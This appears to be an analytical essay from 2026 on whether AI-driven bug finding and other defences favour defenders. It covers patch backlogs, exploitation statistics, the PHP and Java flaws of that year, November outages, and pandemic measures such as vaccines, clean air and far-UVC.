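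Garrity, whose employer sells information about vulnerabilities, still considers AI "incredibly valuable" for finding them. Nobody seriously disputes that the model finds real flaws much faster than people can. The doubts are about how many of those flaws are dangerous and how many have fixes.

### Why faster finding can mean fewer fixes

The slowest step determines how many flaws get fixed. If a project can fix 5 flaws a week and receives 10 reports, its backlog grows by 5 a week. If the reports double to 20, the project still fixes 5, and the backlog grows by 15 a week.

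In practice, the situation can be worse because the same people have to check the reports and write the fixes. Suppose all the reports are genuine, and a maintainer with 40 hours a week needs 1 hour to check each report and 7 hours to fix each flaw.

| Reports per week | Hours spent checking | Hours left for fixing | Flaws fixed | Growth in backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 35 | 5 | 0 |
| 12 | 12 | 28 | 4 | 8 |
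| 26 | 26 | 14 | 2 | 24 |
| 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 |

Too many reports can therefore reduce the number of fixes. The maintainer could leave some unread, but might then miss the most dangerous flaw. Knowing about more flaws helps only if the maintainer can quickly tell which are worst, and Claude's severity ratings are not yet a reliable guide.

The dashboard shows a similar queue. Between 22 May and 2 November, the number of reported flaws rose by about 150 a week and the number of patched ones by about 23. The dashboard's totals for May, late August and November suggest that patching did not speed up, even though the number of projects receiving reports more than doubled. At 23 patches a week, the 4,458 reported flaws without a known patch would take almost four years to clear. That estimate exaggerates the problem, since some of the reports are false alarms, some of the flaws already have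 fixes that Anthropic doesn't know about, and maintainers will decide that others aren't worth fixing.

Maintainers have complained about this. Anthropic reported in May that several were "severely capacity constrained", and that some had asked it to send reports more slowly because they needed time to design patches. They were also receiving large numbers of poor AI-generated reports from other people. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* reported that a reviewer of Linux code gave up part of the role in November because of the time wasted on low-quality AI patches.

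Delaying reports is risky too, because other people are looking for the same flaws. Garrity found 18 cases in which somebody had patched a flaw before Anthropic reported it. If well-meaning researchers are finding the same flaws independently, attackers presumably are as well, and a report that Anthropic hasn't sent does nothing to stop them.

Organisations with paid staff have done much better at fixing flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities for a single version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using Anthropic's Claude Security product patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly because they were fixing their own code and didn't have to persuade a volunteer to do it. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found, according to *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026). Glasswing's original budget was not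 well suited to helping volunteer maintainers, because its credits were worth up to 25 times its cash donations to open-source groups. Maintainers can use credits to find flaws and write patches, but not to pay for anyone's time.

AI could still relieve the bottleneck it has created. In the second row of the table, a tool that halved the time needed for each fix would raise the number of fixes from 4 to 8. Many Glasswing partners already use Mythos Preview to write patches. The outside firms help by sending maintainers reports that take less time to check.

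There are signs of this in the Linux kernel. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026) covers an 8 November message from Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads its development. He wrote that AI had driven much of the recent fixing. In BPF, which lets users run small programs inside the kernel, fixes were now outpacing new bug reports. Torvalds wrote that most other areas probably hadn't reached that point and that the tide "may" be starting to turn, which is more cautious than one headline's claim that the flood of bug reports had peaked. Linux has far more paid developers than most open-source projects, so it should be among the first to recover.

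### Does defence win if both sides keep improving?

Glasswing gave defenders a temporary lead. A separate argument is that defenders will eventually win even without a lead, because better tools help them more than they help attackers.

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, 2019) examines how the offence-defence balance changes as both sides invest more. In its model of attacks on software, extra investment by both sides favours attackers at first, then defenders once investment is high enough.

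A simplified version shows why. Suppose a program has 10 flaws, and attacker and defender each find any given flaw with probability p, independently of each other. The defender fixes a fraction f of the flaws it finds. The attacker succeeds by finding at least one flaw that the defender hasn't fixed, and the probability of this is

1 − (1 − p(1 − fp))¹⁰.

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw, p | Chance of a successful attack if the defender fixes everything it finds | Same, if it fixes 80% |
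|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 9% |
| 10% | 61% | 62% |
| 50% | 94% | 97% |
| 90% | 61% | 95% |
| 99% | 9% | 90% |

When both sides are bad at finding flaws, the attacker usually finds nothing. When both are moderately good, each finds several, and the attacker will probably have one that the defender missed. When both are excellent, the defender has already found nearly everything the attacker could, but this helps only if the defender can fix those flaws. If a fifth of the flaws go unfixed, improving from finding 50% of them to finding 99% barely lowers the risk, so a shortage of maintainers could prolong the attackers' advantage for years.

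It is probably too pessimistic to assume that attackers and defenders find flaws independently. If both sides use similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws, leaving fewer that only the attacker finds. But the assumption of equal skill may be too optimistic, because a volunteer project may be defending itself against a government.

#### Old code is finite

*There's only so much code* (Dontje, 2026), from the security researchers at Cisco Talos, argues that most of the new vulnerabilities come from old code in widely used products, where flaws have been accumulating for decades. Once developers have worked through that backlog and check new code with AI as they write it, discoveries should level off and then decline.

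We can't tell from one model's scan how many old flaws are left. Mozilla had checked Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6, and two versions later Mythos Preview found more than ten times as many vulnerabilities. A project that has fixed everything today's best model can find may face a new backlog when the next model arrives. The supply of old flaws must be finite, so there should eventually be little left to find, but nobody knows how many generations of models that will take.

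#### Checking code before release

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that developers will have the same bug-finding AI as attackers and can use it before they release their software. A flaw that they fix before release needs no report, disclosure period or update for users to install, so this would avoid most of the queue described above. Some Glasswing partners already check their code this way. According to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*, Mozilla has argued that AI could eventually end zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that developers don't know about.

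The difficulty is that people keep using software for a long time. A developer who releases a program in 2026 can check it only with the models of 2026, while an attacker in 2031 can use the models of 2031. The developer would have to keep checking the program and issuing updates, and users would have to install them.

#### Proofs for 123 libraries

Formal verification could remove some of this difficulty. A developer states exactly what a program must never do, then writes a mathematical proof that the program never does it, and a computer checks the proof. Even a more capable model can't find an exception to a correct proof.

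Until recently, this took far too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. In some cases, Claude first had to patch bugs it had found. Anthropic carried out the project with Theorem.

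A proof covers only the property it states, under the conditions it states. One of the new proofs shows that test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error, as long as they do one thing at a time and their input stays below a set size. Memory errors are a good place to start, because they make up most of the flaws on Anthropic's public list. But one of the worst flaws Mythos Preview found in the cryptography library wolfSSL let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine. A proof that wolfSSL had no memory errors would not have ruled this out. Developers would also have needed to correctly specify what counts as a valid certificate, and people can make mistakes in specifications as well as in code.

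#### New code and abandoned code

AI also produces a lot of new code that defenders must protect. If developers write eight times as much code as before, as Anthropic's typical engineer now does, and the code has half as many flaws per line, they create four times as many flaws. Checks before release would have to catch three quarters of those flaws to keep the number that reaches users from rising.

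It is unclear whether AI-written code has fewer flaws per line than human-written code. Root Evidence (2025) cites a finding by the security company Veracode that about 45% of AI-generated code contained at least one flaw from a standard list of common ones. That finding is a year old, and models have improved a lot since. The figure also means little without the equivalent for human programmers. According to Lawfare, experts no longer know whether AI-generated code is safer, riskier or just vulnerable in different ways.

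Abandoned software is a harder problem because the case for defence depends on someone fixing the flaws. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, Schneier expects connected devices such as cars, refrigerators and security cameras to be especially vulnerable, along with the industrial systems in power grids, refineries and chemical plants, because their software tends to be much lower quality. The company that made a cheap camera may have gone out of business or lost interest in it. An open-weight model can help an attacker find the camera's flaws, but nobody will write a patch, and many owners won't know they need one. Abandoned devices like this stay exposed until somebody unplugs them or puts them behind other protection.

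## The 2026 flood of software patches and what attackers did

When a developer releases a patch, nearly every machine that runs the software still has the old version, and attackers can study the patch before users install it. An attacker can compare the two versions, see which lines the developer changed, and work out what was wrong with them. The attacker can then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in, and scan the internet for machines that still run the old version.

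Publishing a patch can therefore make most users less safe for a while, especially if nobody else had noticed the flaw. Developers publish anyway, because attackers might find the flaw on their own and users can't remove it without the patch. AI helps attackers read patches and write exploits faster, before users have installed the update. It has also given attackers many more chances to do this, because it finds many more flaws for developers to patch.

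### More than 100,000 flaws in a year

Most public software flaws get a number in a shared catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The count for 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the 2025 total, according to Hendrix and Faler. Microsoft publishes most of its fixes on one Tuesday each month. Dontje puts the average monthly release at about 100 flaws before June, compared with 975 in September and 1,415 in October. Oracle's November update contained 652 security patches (Cerrudo, 2026, *Oracle's 652 Security Patches Target Java, Critical Flaws*).

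These counts overstate the extra work for users. A Windows computer normally gets a month's fixes in one update, so an office that runs little except Windows has about as many updates to install as before. The work has grown more for a bank or hospital that uses products from hundreds of suppliers, because each supplier issues its own fixes and any fix might break something.

### How many of the flaws attackers used

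The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a list of flaws it knows attackers have used. *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* (Rosendahl, 2026) compared this list with the CVE catalogue of disclosed flaws at the end of September. Disclosures had risen 105% in a year, while additions to CISA's list had risen 37%. The list had grown by 30% the year before, so 37% isn't a dramatic change. Dontje, Rosendahl's colleague at Cisco Talos, adds that attackers used only 3 of the 975 flaws in Microsoft's September release.

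Google found faster growth in exploitation. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) counted 127 exploited flaws in all of 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026, according to Markovic (2026) in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*. The monthly average rose by roughly two thirds, from about 11 to 18. Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, gives Google's figure for the growth in exploitation as almost 100%, presumably from a different comparison.

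Old flaws may explain much of the difference between Google's figures and Talos's. A third of the additions to CISA's list are flaws from 2025 or earlier, while Google seems to have counted only flaws that became public and came under attack in the same period. Attacks on new flaws could therefore be growing quickly while attacks on old ones grow slowly.

By Google's count, attackers used about 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026. The 2025 share must have been at least 0.25%, since fewer than 50,000 flaws were disclosed that year. So attackers ignored nearly all flaws in both years, and the number they used grew almost as fast as the number disclosed.

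Google's researchers think most of the growth comes from flaws that already had patches. Attacks on zero-days, which have no patch yet, rose from an average of 8 a month to 11. If the totals include all the zero-day attacks, then attacks on flaws with patches, which faster installation could prevent, rose from about 3 a month to 7.

Attackers also move quickly once they have picked a flaw. The security company Rapid7 tracked 43 serious flaws that attackers began using in the third quarter of 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, reports that the average gap between disclosure and attack was three days. If this average is a mean, the flaws attacked in the first week were attacked within about a day and a half on average, because the other 29% took more than seven days each.

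The 71% is a share of the flaws that attackers used, not of all flaws. Most of the 100,000 have never been attacked, as far as anyone knows. The figure is probably a little too high, because attackers may still start using some of the summer's flaws, and those late attacks would lower it.

### PHP in October and Java in November

*5 Things To Know About 'Critical' PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026) describes two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web, including sites built with WordPress. The flaws, together called PHP2Shell, let an attacker run commands on a server without a password. The faulty code was more than a decade old. Researchers at the security company Wiz said that with AI, one person had done in a week what would once have taken an excellent team months.

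Somebody leaked details of two critical flaws in PHP before the developers were ready to publish them. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the patches came out on 21 October. System operators spent that day finding out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and how to tell whether it had worked. Widespread attempts to exploit the flaws began soon after the release, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026).

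The attacks did much less damage than these facts suggest. On 22 October, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin, 2026) reported millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of no successful attacks. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) counted 1,187 internet addresses sending such attacks over the first five days, with the number of new ones holding steady at about 130 a day towards the end. No public exploit worked reliably against PHP's standard settings. SC Media UK later published *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*.

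PHP users then had to patch again. On 19 November, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reported fixes for seven more critical flaws, one of which existed because the October fix was incomplete.

Calif, the security firm that found the PHP flaws, also found the Java one. Calif says Java, another very common programming language, powers about 90% of Fortune 500 companies. Using AI, a Calif researcher found the flaw in an hour and wrote a working exploit in two more, for less than $200. *CISA warns of ‘Java4Shell,’ an AI-found Java bug* (Greig, 2026) reports that CISA told organisations on 17 November to patch immediately. However, no single exploit works everywhere, because each system may need different steps. Calif is withholding its exploits for particular products until users have had a chance to upgrade.

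### Why attackers have left most flaws alone

Attackers may have been slow to adopt AI themselves. Only 8% of the threat reports Rapid7 tracked described AI playing a working part, and people still chose the targets. Christiaan Beek, Rapid7's vice president of intelligence, said company boards often confuse AI's success at finding flaws with actual exploitation, which "hasn't materialized".

The fastest attackers are well ahead of this average. In May, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to build a zero-day exploit. They planned to use it widely to get past two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool, but their own mistakes probably spoiled the attack. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that by November, Google and its security firm Mandiant had found an AI system that attacked already-patched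 flaws without any human input. The gap of about six months between these cases suggests an adoption lag of months for the most capable attackers, although different groups may have been responsible and earlier successes could have gone unnoticed.

The 8% is probably too low as well, because an attacker who asks a chatbot to explain a patch leaves no sign of it in the victim's network. But slow adoption can't be the main reason attackers use so few flaws, because they used about as small a share in 2025, before the flood of AI discoveries.

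A better explanation is that most flaws are no use to attackers. Criminals want a flaw in popular software that anyone can reach over the internet and that they can exploit every time. Attackers could use 34 of the 43 flaws in Rapid7's sample without a password or a mistake by the victim. Once criminals have one good way into a thousand companies, a second way into the same companies is worth much less to them. The PHP flaws got the most public attention but were still awkward to use.

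A weakness of this explanation is that AI seems to find relatively dangerous flaws. In Google's study, half of the flaws that AI had probably discovered could let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. Google's analysts rated 39% of the AI discoveries as low risk, compared with 69% of the rest. They think the AI discoveries tend to be riskier largely because researchers point AI at sensitive systems.

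Attackers may also be using more flaws than anyone has noticed, or may not have started yet. Alspach cites a warning from the security company SentinelOne that attackers could use the PHP flaws to steal passwords from a server's memory without running any code, which many detection tools would miss. The old flaws on CISA's list show that some attacks start a year or more after disclosure. One of these flaws had no known attacks when it was new, so a lack of known attacks doesn't make the 2026 flaws safe to ignore. This explanation is the hardest to test because undetected attacks leave the same record as no attacks.

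The explanations differ in what they predict for 2027:

| Explanation | Number of flaws attackers use in 2027 | Other evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers adopt AI slowly | Rises faster than disclosures | AI appears in far more than 8% of threat reports |
| Most flaws are no use to attackers | Rises slowly, even if disclosures double again | Attackers keep choosing flaws that need no password |
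| Attacks come later | Rises even if disclosures level off | Well over a third of additions to CISA's list are flaws from earlier years |
| Attacks go unnoticed | May not change in official counts | Investigators discover break-ins that began in 2026 |

More than one of these explanations could be true. The share is probably so small because most flaws aren't useful to attackers, and slow adoption may explain why attacks haven't risen even faster. The effect of slow adoption will fade as attackers catch up, but flaws that are useless to them may stay that way. AI could also make some flaws more useful, for example by working out with little effort the different steps that each Java system requires, or by combining several minor flaws into a serious attack, as Mythos Preview did with Linux.

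Some people in the industry expect worse. Hendrix and Faler quote a November warning from Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy head of information security, that a "vulnerability tsunami" was a few months away and would leave too little time to patch critical infrastructure. deSouza (2026), in *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*, expects AI to eventually make code harder to attack than ever, after a "critical window of risk". Clinton and deSouza both work for companies that sell AI and security products. By Google's count, attacks didn't grow faster than disclosures in 2026, and they would have to in 2027 for Clinton to be right.

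### Did the rush to patch cause November's outages?

Patches installed in a hurry can break the systems they are meant to protect. Many people thought a series of outages between 12 and 17 November showed this danger. Microsoft's email failed in more than 70 countries, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped all departures in the United States, and customers of several banks couldn't get to their money. Senator Mark Warner blamed the outages on organisations rushing to fix flaws that AI had found.

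The evidence that the patches caused outages is thin. Hochstein (2026), in *Incidents in the news*, reviewed public reports on nine outages and found an explicit link to vulnerability patching in only one, at the National Security Agency (NSA), where a patch for PHP flaws slowed a classified internal network. The FAA's outage began with work on network equipment at a site in Arkansas. At Workday, which runs payroll for other companies, a backup site unexpectedly wrote to the live databases. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug. Apple blamed an internal update, which may have been a security fix. Some of the other organisations gave no detailed cause.

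American officials have said less about the recent outages than some headlines imply. ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) quotes Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who attributed the outages to "maintenance and technical changes", a phrase that covers a lot besides security patches. Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, complained that nobody had fully explained anything.

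It isn't even clear that outages are becoming more common. Downdetector, a site where people report failing services, received 6.4 million reports from the United States that week, four times the usual number. But *'The whole internet screams at once'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that large outages in Downdetector's data have become rarer since about 2022, leaving aside the pandemic years. Mark Giles, research director at Downdetector's parent company, thought the timing looked like "a bit of a coincidence". Downdetector's data don't show what causes an outage, so patches could still be causing a growing share of outages even as the total falls.

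The NSA case also suggests that even an organisation full of security experts doesn't patch everything in three days. If the patch was for the October flaws, as the reports suggest, the agency was still installing it on part of its network almost four weeks after its release. Waiting may have been sensible, because an internal classified network is hard for outsiders to reach.

### Deciding what to patch first

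Rushing patches takes extra labour even when nothing breaks, and few organisations could bring in 1,000 contractors as Bank of America did. If attackers use one flaw in 431, an organisation that rushes every fix will, for each one it needed urgently, also rush about 430 that it could have tested properly.

Organisations could rush only the urgent patches. CISA issued a directive this year on prioritising updates by risk, and Rosendahl notes that its list of exploited flaws now marks those for which organisations must also check whether attackers have already got in. But the list comes too late to give much warning. CISA added 29% of the 2026 flaws on it the day they became public, so attackers had probably struck first. For the rest, an organisation that waits for CISA to confirm an attack is relying on attackers to hit someone else first. The share added on the day they became public was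 only two percentage points lower in 2025, which is why Rosendahl doesn't see a zero-day apocalypse.

Organisations do better if they judge for themselves which flaws attackers will want to exploit. If attackers can exploit a flaw in an internet-facing server without a password, it should be patched before a flaw in an office printer, whatever the official severity scores. Organisations also have to know what software they own, which is hard because products often contain PHP or Java without the buyer realising it.

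### The exposure window for fast and slow organisations

The exposure window introduced earlier, D − (H + A), shows how much an organisation's own speed matters. Here, time is counted from the patch's release. Publishing the patch informs attackers and defenders at once, so H is zero, and Rapid7's average suggests that A is about three days. The values of D below are plausible assumptions, not measurements. The company installs updates monthly, so the average wait is 15 days, and it tests them for a week. The hospital does maintenance every three months, so the average wait is 45 days, and equipment suppliers need another 30 days to approve the change.

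| Organisation | Days to install, D | Window if attackers need 3 days | Window if they need 1 day | Window if they start 4 days before the patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm with automatic updates | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Company with monthly updates | 22 | 19 | 21 | 26 |
| Hospital with quarterly maintenance | 75 | 72 | 74 | 79 |
| Owner of an unsupported device | never | never closes | never closes | never closes |

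If AI cut attackers' preparation from three days to one, the hospital's window of exposure would grow by less than 3%, while switching to monthly updates would shorten it by almost three quarters. The small firm is safe in both cases, unless attackers know about the flaw before the patch exists, as happened with PHP.

The number of flaws matters as well as the length of each window. At the rate Rapid7 found, attackers would begin using about 170 serious flaws a year. Suppose one in twenty of these, or about nine a year, affects software that the hospital runs. With a window of 72 days for each, the hospital would have an average of 1.8 open at any time (9 × 72 ÷ 365), and the company with monthly updates would have about 0.5. If attackers used twice as many flaws, these averages would double to about 3.6 and 1, even if attackers became no faster.

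The last row of the table covers many machines. Webb (2026) estimated in *PHP Core RCE Zero Day CVE-2026-109618/109619 Critical Fix* that about 884,000 servers ran versions of PHP too old to receive a fix. This was slightly too pessimistic, because PHP's security team wrote minimal fixes for three old versions. But someone has to add those fixes to the program by hand, and people who haven't upgraded for years are unlikely to do that.

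### Why slow organisations used to get away with it

In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone examine what they call trailing-edge organisations, which depend on old software, have few security staff and install patches slowly. A small firm may patch slowly because it reasonably judges that it has too little worth stealing to attract a skilled attacker.

AI changes that calculation by making each attack cheaper. Suppose an attack on a small clinic has a 5% chance of earning a criminal $20,000, so it brings in $1,000 on average. A criminal whose time and tools cost $5,000 per attack will leave the clinic alone. If AI reduces the cost to $200, the attack becomes profitable, even though the clinic is no richer and no easier to break into. Murphy and Stone expect such organisations to face more attackers and more frequent attacks, with less time to respond.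 Patching as fast as today's best defenders would therefore not be enough.

Attackers already benefit from slow patching, a kind of friction that delays only defenders. A third of CISA's additions date from 2025 or earlier. Developers fixed most of these flaws long ago, and attackers would have no reason to use them if everyone had installed the fixes. Rosendahl calls this backlog of uninstalled fixes "patch debt".

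### Isolation and automatic updates

An organisation that can't patch in three days can try to keep attackers from reaching the flaw. It can disconnect a machine from the internet or let it communicate only with the few systems it needs. It can also put a filter in front of the machine, which security companies call a virtual patch, to block requests designed to trigger the flaw. CrowdSec had a virtual patch ready for PHP 3 hours and 47 minutes before the developers released their fix, and it blocked attacks from 17 addresses before the flaws had CVE numbers. Dontje also recommends such temporary protections, along with tools that watch for unusual behaviour, since defenders can't anticipate every flaw.

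Isolation protects abandoned software, and it also protects against flaws that nobody has discovered yet if it stops attackers from reaching the machine. A filter gives weaker protection, because attackers may find a way to trigger the flaw that the filter doesn't recognise. But a hospital can't disconnect everything, because some machines, such as scanners, need to send images to doctors' computers. An attacker who gets into one of those computers may be able to reach the scanner from there.

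Automatic updates deal with D directly. They are most valuable to organisations with nobody to read security bulletins, which are also the most likely to patch last. But a faulty update reaches everybody at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate.

Developers can limit this damage by releasing an update in stages. They might send it to 1% of machines, wait six hours, send it to 10%, and finish within a day if nothing goes wrong. An update that crashed every machine it reached would then crash only 1% of them, and most users would still get the patch before attackers were ready, which usually takes a few days. But Calif's researcher turned the Java flaw into a working exploit in two hours. If criminals could do the same with every patch, they could attack the other 99% of machines before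 the six-hour trial ended.

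## Pandemic defences: vaccines, clean air and early detection

A software company can copy a patch to a million computers at almost no cost, but most defences against a pandemic are physical. If friction slows defenders more than attackers, the effect should be large for pandemics.

Vitalik Buterin is nonetheless optimistic about these defences. They are a large part of defensive acceleration, or d/acc, his proposal to speed up technologies that protect people, preferably without central control.

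### Buterin's 18-fold estimate

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin combines three measures against airborne disease. Better ventilation, filters and germicidal ultraviolet light would cut transmission by a factor of 4. Tests that told people within hours that they were infected, so they could quarantine at once, would cut it by a factor of 3, and a simple boost to the airways' immune defences would cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together these give an 18-fold reduction. Buterin puts the total at "perhaps 10-20x" and expects it to stop every existing airborne disease, even measles.

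The reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune or taking precautions. An outbreak shrinks when each case leads to fewer than one new case. Estimates of R0 for measles usually run from 12 to 18. An 18-fold cut would lower this to between 0.67 and 1, so an outbreak would shrink unless R0 was at the top of the range. With a 10-fold cut, the lower end of Buterin's range, each case would lead to between 1.2 and 1.8 more, and measles would keep spreading.

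Much smaller cuts in transmission can stop less infectious diseases. The first strain of Covid-19 had an R0 of roughly 3, so even a 10-fold cut would have stopped it easily.

The three factors are rough guesses, and Buterin calls the essay's arguments speculative. Multiplying them also assumes each measure works equally well on the transmission left by the others. This is doubtful, because people who learn they are infected go home, where they may infect their families. If 30% of transmission happens at home and every building except homes gets clean air, clean air would cut total transmission by a factor of about 2.1 (1 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7/4)) instead of 4. The three measures together would cut it by a factor of about 9.5. However, Buterin thinks the technology could eventually do far better than these figures.

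### How much transmission the defences must cover

The estimate describes full deployment, and real deployment would be partial. As an illustration, suppose that a share c of transmission happens where the defences are working and cut it by a factor of m, while the rest has no protection. Each case then leads to

R = R0 × (1 − c + c/m)

new cases, and the outbreak shrinks only if

c > (1 − 1/R0) ÷ (1 − 1/m).

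| R0 | Coverage needed with clean air alone (m = 4) | With a 10-fold cut | With an 18-fold cut | With perfect protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 89% | 74% | 71% | 67% |
| 6 | impossible | 93% | 88% | 83% |
| 12 | impossible | impossible | 97% | 92% |
| 15 | impossible | impossible | 99% | 93% |
| 18 | impossible | impossible | 100% | 94% |

Once the defences work reasonably well, making them more effective achieves little. Going from an 18-fold cut to perfect protection lowers the coverage needed for a disease like early Covid-19 only from 71% to 67%. Using AI to invent a better lamp would therefore help much less than putting existing lamps in more rooms.

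The formula assumes that each place has all the defences or none, and that nobody is immune at the start. It also ignores changes in behaviour. People would stay at home during a frightening epidemic even without being told to, which would lower the coverage needed. Because c is a share of transmission, protecting a crowded waiting room raises it more than protecting an empty office. The most optimistic assumption is that the gaps in protection are spread evenly. If a country protected 90% of transmission on average but one city had no protection at all, the disease could spread freely in that city.

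Protection that falls short of the threshold is still much better than none. With an R0 of 3, cutting half of transmission 18-fold means each case leads to about 1.6 others. If each round of infection takes five days, one case then leads to about 100 new cases in the tenth round, on day 50, compared with about 59,000 without protection. Partial coverage can't stop such an outbreak, but it can allow more time for a vaccine.

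### The Covid-19 vaccine

Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus on 11 January 2020. Moderna's vaccine then went through these steps:

| Step | Finished | Days taken |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine | 13 January 2020 | 2 |
| Making and checking the first doses | 16 March | 63 |
| Early trials | 27 July | 133 |
| Final trial and US authorisation | 18 December | 144 |

Britain had authorised a similar vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech on 2 December, a little under 11 months after the genome came out. Buterin told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that runs a podcast, that making such powerful vaccines within a year showed how much technology had improved over the previous decade.

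Delivery took longer than development. About half the world's people had completed a first course of vaccination by January 2022, some 13 months after the first authorisations. In low-income countries, only about one person in ten had received a dose by then.

If AI had made the design step instant, Moderna would have saved two days out of 342 on its COVID-19 vaccine. The step was so short because researchers had already spent years studying related viruses. Designing a vaccine for an unfamiliar virus could take far longer, and AI could save a great deal of that time. Bengio and colleagues report that AI tools can design new proteins and that AI agents can automate rounds of design and testing. Many of the designs fail in the laboratory, but testing them is much faster than designing proteins by hand.

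Trials took 277 of the 342 days, and much of that time is hard to cut. A final trial compares how many vaccinated and unvaccinated people fall ill, so the researchers have to wait until enough of them do. Suppose 15,000 volunteers receive a placebo and 1 in 1,000 of them catches the disease each week. The trial then records 15 placebo cases a week and needs ten weeks to reach 150. AI can find volunteers, check the data and draft the application to the regulator, but it can't make the volunteers catch the disease sooner. Recruiting twice as many people would halve the wait, while clean air would lengthen it because fewer volunteers would get infected.

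### The 100 Days Mission

Governments and drug companies have agreed on a much faster target. According to GloPID-R (2025), a network of research funders, the 100 Days Mission aims to make tests, treatments and vaccines available within 100 days in a future pandemic. For Covid-19, that would have meant a vaccine by 20 April 2020, more than seven months before the first one was authorised.

In the example above, a hundred days is long enough for 20 rounds of infection. With half of transmission covered, one initial case leads to about 10,000 new cases in the twentieth round. Without protection, the formula gives 3.5 billion, so in practice the disease would already have reached most of the population. A fast vaccine and partial clean-air coverage therefore protect much better together than either does alone. A deliberate release could begin with many infections at once, which would mean more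 cases by the time a vaccine was ready.

The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat (IPPS), which monitors the 100 Days Mission, found in January 2026 that the target was not yet achievable in many areas, according to Pasteur Network's *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (2026). IPPS's *100 Days Mission Scorecard 3.0* shows that research funding has fallen for most pathogens and types of product, and that most candidate products are stuck at phase 1, the first stage of human trials. Companies and governments have candidates but aren't paying to test them further, so AI that supplied more candidates would mostly add to the number waiting for trials. The secretariat will close in March 2027.

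IPPS also says the closure of major American programmes has disrupted work on tests, treatments and vaccines. In August 2025, for example, the US health department began winding down 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, the type that Moderna and Pfizer made. The government has since partly changed direction. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* describes a revival of biosecurity work after earlier cuts, prompted by fear of AI-enabled attacks.

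### Lamps and filters

Clean air has an advantage over vaccines in the exposure-window model. Work on a vaccine can't start until somebody has identified the pathogen, so the defenders' time D runs while people are getting infected. Filters and lamps work on pathogens nobody has seen before, so a country could install them years ahead and have an exposure window of zero for that defence.

Few places have done so, although the idea is old. In *Far-UVC Light*, a presentation hosted by the US drug regulator, Brenner cites a Philadelphia school that used germicidal ultraviolet light in 1941. Conventional germicidal lamps can hurt eyes and skin, so installers usually aim them at the air above people's heads. Far-UVC is a newer kind of germicidal light, with wavelengths of 200 to 235 nanometres. Huang (2025), in *Lighting The Way*, describes it as safe for people, so the lamps can shine on an occupied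 room. Brenner sees far-UVC as an addition to ventilation and filters, which can clean only as much air as they can move.

There is less evidence that far-UVC prevents disease than that it kills microbes. *The impact of far-UVC on pathogen reduction in healthcare facility built environments* (Anderson, Lott and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the research and found strong results in laboratories but limited evidence from real buildings. Works in Progress' *Flipping the switch on far-UVC* explains that this evidence is slow to arrive because no manufacturer will pay for an expensive clinical trial that would help its competitors as much as itself. Without a trial, cautious institutions won't recommend the lamps, and the public has nobody to trust. Gaps in regulation and worries about commercial misuse have also slowed deployment, according to Infection Control Today (2025).

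AI can't solve a funding problem like this one, but it could remove some of the other delays. PNNL's *Radiometric Testing of Germicidal UV Products, Round 2* (2026) compares eight ultraviolet fixtures with their manufacturers' claims. PNNL, a US government laboratory, bought the fixtures between March and June 2023 and published the report in March 2026. The longest test ran for 500 hours, or about three weeks. Most of the remaining two and three-quarter years must have been spent arranging the tests, analysing the results, writing and reviewing, and AI can already help with much of that.

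Filters need no such research, since shops already sell portable air cleaners. It is harder to get building owners to install enough of them. In 2023, the engineering society ASHRAE published Standard 241, which sets out how much clean air a building needs to limit the spread of infection. Owners can generally ignore it unless a local building code adopts it, and there seems to be no national count of the buildings that comply.

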